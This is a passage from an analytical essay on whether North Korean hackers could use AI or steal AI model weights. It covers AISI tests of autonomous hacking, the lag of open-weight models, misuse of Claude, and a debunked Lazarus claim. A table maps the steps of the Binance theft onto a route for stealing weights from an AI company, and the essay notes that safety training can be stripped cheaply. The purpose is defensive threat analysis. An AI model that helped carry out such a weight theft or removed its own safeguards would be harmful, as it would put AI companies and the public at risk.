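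AI providers can see only what happens on their own models. In August 2026 the South Korean security firm Genians reported that Kimsuky was running AI models offline, according to The Block's *North Korea's Kimsuky integrates AI into cyberattacks targeting crypto and finance* (2026). The Next Web's *North Korea's hackers are building their own AI tools* adds that Kimsuky used AI to search stolen documents, transcribe speech, write convincing financial reports as bait and improve its malware. Nobody has independently verified the findings. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) lists China, Russia, Iran and Yemen as the countries tied to the cases in Anthropic's September report. If Genians is right, the absence of North Korean cases from such a report is weak evidence that North Korea is not using AI.

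In each case, AI helped the hackers do more of what they already did. None involved a method that RAND would have considered beyond OC3. Most of the cases date from 2025 and the first half of 2026, and the strongest AI models have since become much better at hacking.

### What tests of AI models imply

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well AI models can attack computer systems without human help. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that the length of hacking task a model could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two models released in April 2026 then substantially exceeded that trend.

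On 1 December AISI published the results of a harder test in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company that does sensitive commercial research. Its network had strong security controls, and the designers had not deliberately left a way in. The models had to gain administrative control of the research department's computers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median cost of a success as $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Either amount is small for a group that makes millions from its smaller thefts.

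The network was easier to attack than a well-defended AI company's would be. No security staff watched it or responded to alarms, one standard Windows protection was off, and a faulty router let the models skip the outer defences. AISI also disabled the models' safeguards against misuse. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, cautioned that the test does not show AI can dependably break into every well-defended organisation. He added that the simulated network may still be more secure than many real ones.

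North Korea could use models like these without safeguards once open-weight models catch up. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, so its developer cannot watch the user or cut off access. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar gap for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

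An open model will probably match the hacking skill of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, later than the January to April 2027 window that a four-to-seven-month lag implies. AISI warned that its result did not show whether open models would repeat the recent jumps by closed ones. The Decoder reported that a later British and American test found the newer open model Kimi K3 far behind the leading American models at turning software flaws into working attacks, although its safeguards did not stop it from helping. Even if the lag grew to 18 months, North Korean hackers could run a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra by March 2028.

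The capability AI seems most likely to give North Korea is a steady supply of zero-days, which RAND scored at 2 for OC3 and 4 for OC4. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's September report describes a small Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates, that used Claude to search network equipment software for flaws around the clock. One of its automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Some may not have been real, but a state with several thousand hackers could do the same on a larger scale.

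That would make North Korea more dangerous without necessarily moving it into the top tier. OC5 requires expertise that is not yet public, and an open-weight model is available to everyone. The strongest states can combine the same models with their own secret research, and they may get the best ones first. AI also can't provide agents inside a telephone company or a tampered chip inside a data centre. North Korea could therefore be much better at cyberattacks in 2029 than in 2026 and still be about as far behind the leaders.

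North Korea's rank matters less to an AI company than what North Korean hackers can break into. The same improvements in AI help defenders, who can use closed models months before comparable open ones exist, but that lead helps only companies that find and fix their flaws in that time.

### Whether the top tier is the right threshold

An AI company protected against criminals but not states could lose its model to an attacker well below OC5. If Ladish's guess of SL2 to SL3 is still roughly right, North Korea already exceeds what most companies can reliably stop. Far weaker attackers have breached large technology companies. Ladish described how Lapsus$, a group made up partly of teenagers, tricked its way into Nvidia and Microsoft and stole source code without using a zero-day.

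The Binance theft suggests a plausible route into an AI company. A limited number of engineers had direct access to the wallets, according to a person quoted in The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026), but the hackers still reached them. An AI company also has internal AI assistants, credentials that can start programs on its servers, and programmers who run other people's code. The table lists the steps of the Binance theft, their likely counterparts at an AI company, and the controls that Thiergart and colleagues propose.

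| Step at Binance | Likely counterpart at an AI company | Control in the draft SL5 standard |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer ran a false employer's program on his work computer | A researcher does the same | Sensitive work happens on a network with no outside connection |
| An internal AI tool helped the thieves reach two colleagues' computers | An AI coding assistant with access to shared systems | AI-run experiments stay in confined areas away from the weights |
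| A stolen token let them start their own container | A token that starts jobs on the training computers | Only tested and signed programs can run near the weights |
| The signing service sent the coins out | A server that holds the weights | A physical limit on how much data can leave |

A company with all these controls would probably stop this route at the first or second step. Few companies are likely to have them all yet, since the task force published its draft only in March 2026. Without them, the route doesn't obviously require more skill at an AI company than it did at Binance.

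The last step differs, however, because model weights are very large files. A private key is 32 bytes long, and a signed transfer of a billion dollars takes a few hundred. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each would fill a terabyte. If the link out of the building carried at most one megabyte a second, copying the model would take almost 12 days. At ten kilobytes a second it would take more than three years. Such a limit works even against an attacker who controls every computer inside, as long as the attacker cannot change the hardware that enforces it.

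The size of model weights gives little protection without a limit on how much data can leave. Anthropic's September report describes suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters who used AI to help them copy more than a terabyte from a technology provider. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their limits might make it impossible to train one model across several sites, so companies will be reluctant to adopt them before they feel threatened. Even a limit strict enough to protect the weights could let through research ideas and small pieces of code, which the task force also wants to protect because a rival could use them to build a comparable model.

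North Korea's motive for stealing a model is also less obvious than its motive at Binance. It can spend or sell stolen coins, but it would need many advanced chips to run a large stolen model and could sell one to only a few governments or companies. Its hackers do steal technical secrets when the state wants them. Crowell & Moring's *North Korean Threat Actors Target European Drone Makers* describes a campaign that sent malware in false job descriptions to learn about drones used in Ukraine. A model that can do research might attract the same interest. Its maker could not monitor or refuse requests to a stolen copy, and Ladish's research group found that a few hundred dollars was enough to strip the safety training from Llama 2, an older open model.

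### The claim that Lazarus targets AI companies

There is no public case of North Korea stealing model weights, though one claim from May 2026 seems to come close. CraftedSignal's *Lazarus Group Targeting AI Models to Enhance Cryptocurrency Theft*, an entry in an online feed of security warnings, states that Lazarus is "actively targeting" AI models such as Claude Mythos. It attributes this claim to an April report by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future.

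Recorded Future's *Lazarus Doesn't Need AGI* appears to be that report. It is about an incident in which outsiders, whom Recorded Future called hobbyists, used Mythos without permission through someone at a contractor on the day Anthropic announced the model. The report describes no North Korean attack on an AI company, but it argues that North Korea would have a strong motive to do the same as the hobbyists, because its thieves would profit from even a 20% to 30% gain in productivity. It also lists three ways to get such access.

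CraftedSignal described those possibilities as things Lazarus was already doing. For instance, it cited the March 2026 poisoning of LiteLLM, a software package that AI developers use, as an example of the group's methods, but Recorded Future had attributed that attack to a different group, TeamPCP. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) had earlier advised readers to wait for primary sources to confirm the claims about Lazarus, and no confirmation has appeared.

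The Mythos incident did not involve stolen weights either. Anthropic was reportedly investigating unauthorised access through a vendor (ZeroFox, 2026). The outsiders could use the model, but it stayed on Anthropic's computers. They had guessed its web address from the names of earlier models.

The claim is therefore no evidence that North Korea has attacked an AI company. The lack of a known case is only modest reassurance, because a company could fail to notice that its weights had been copied far more easily than an exchange could miss an emptied wallet.
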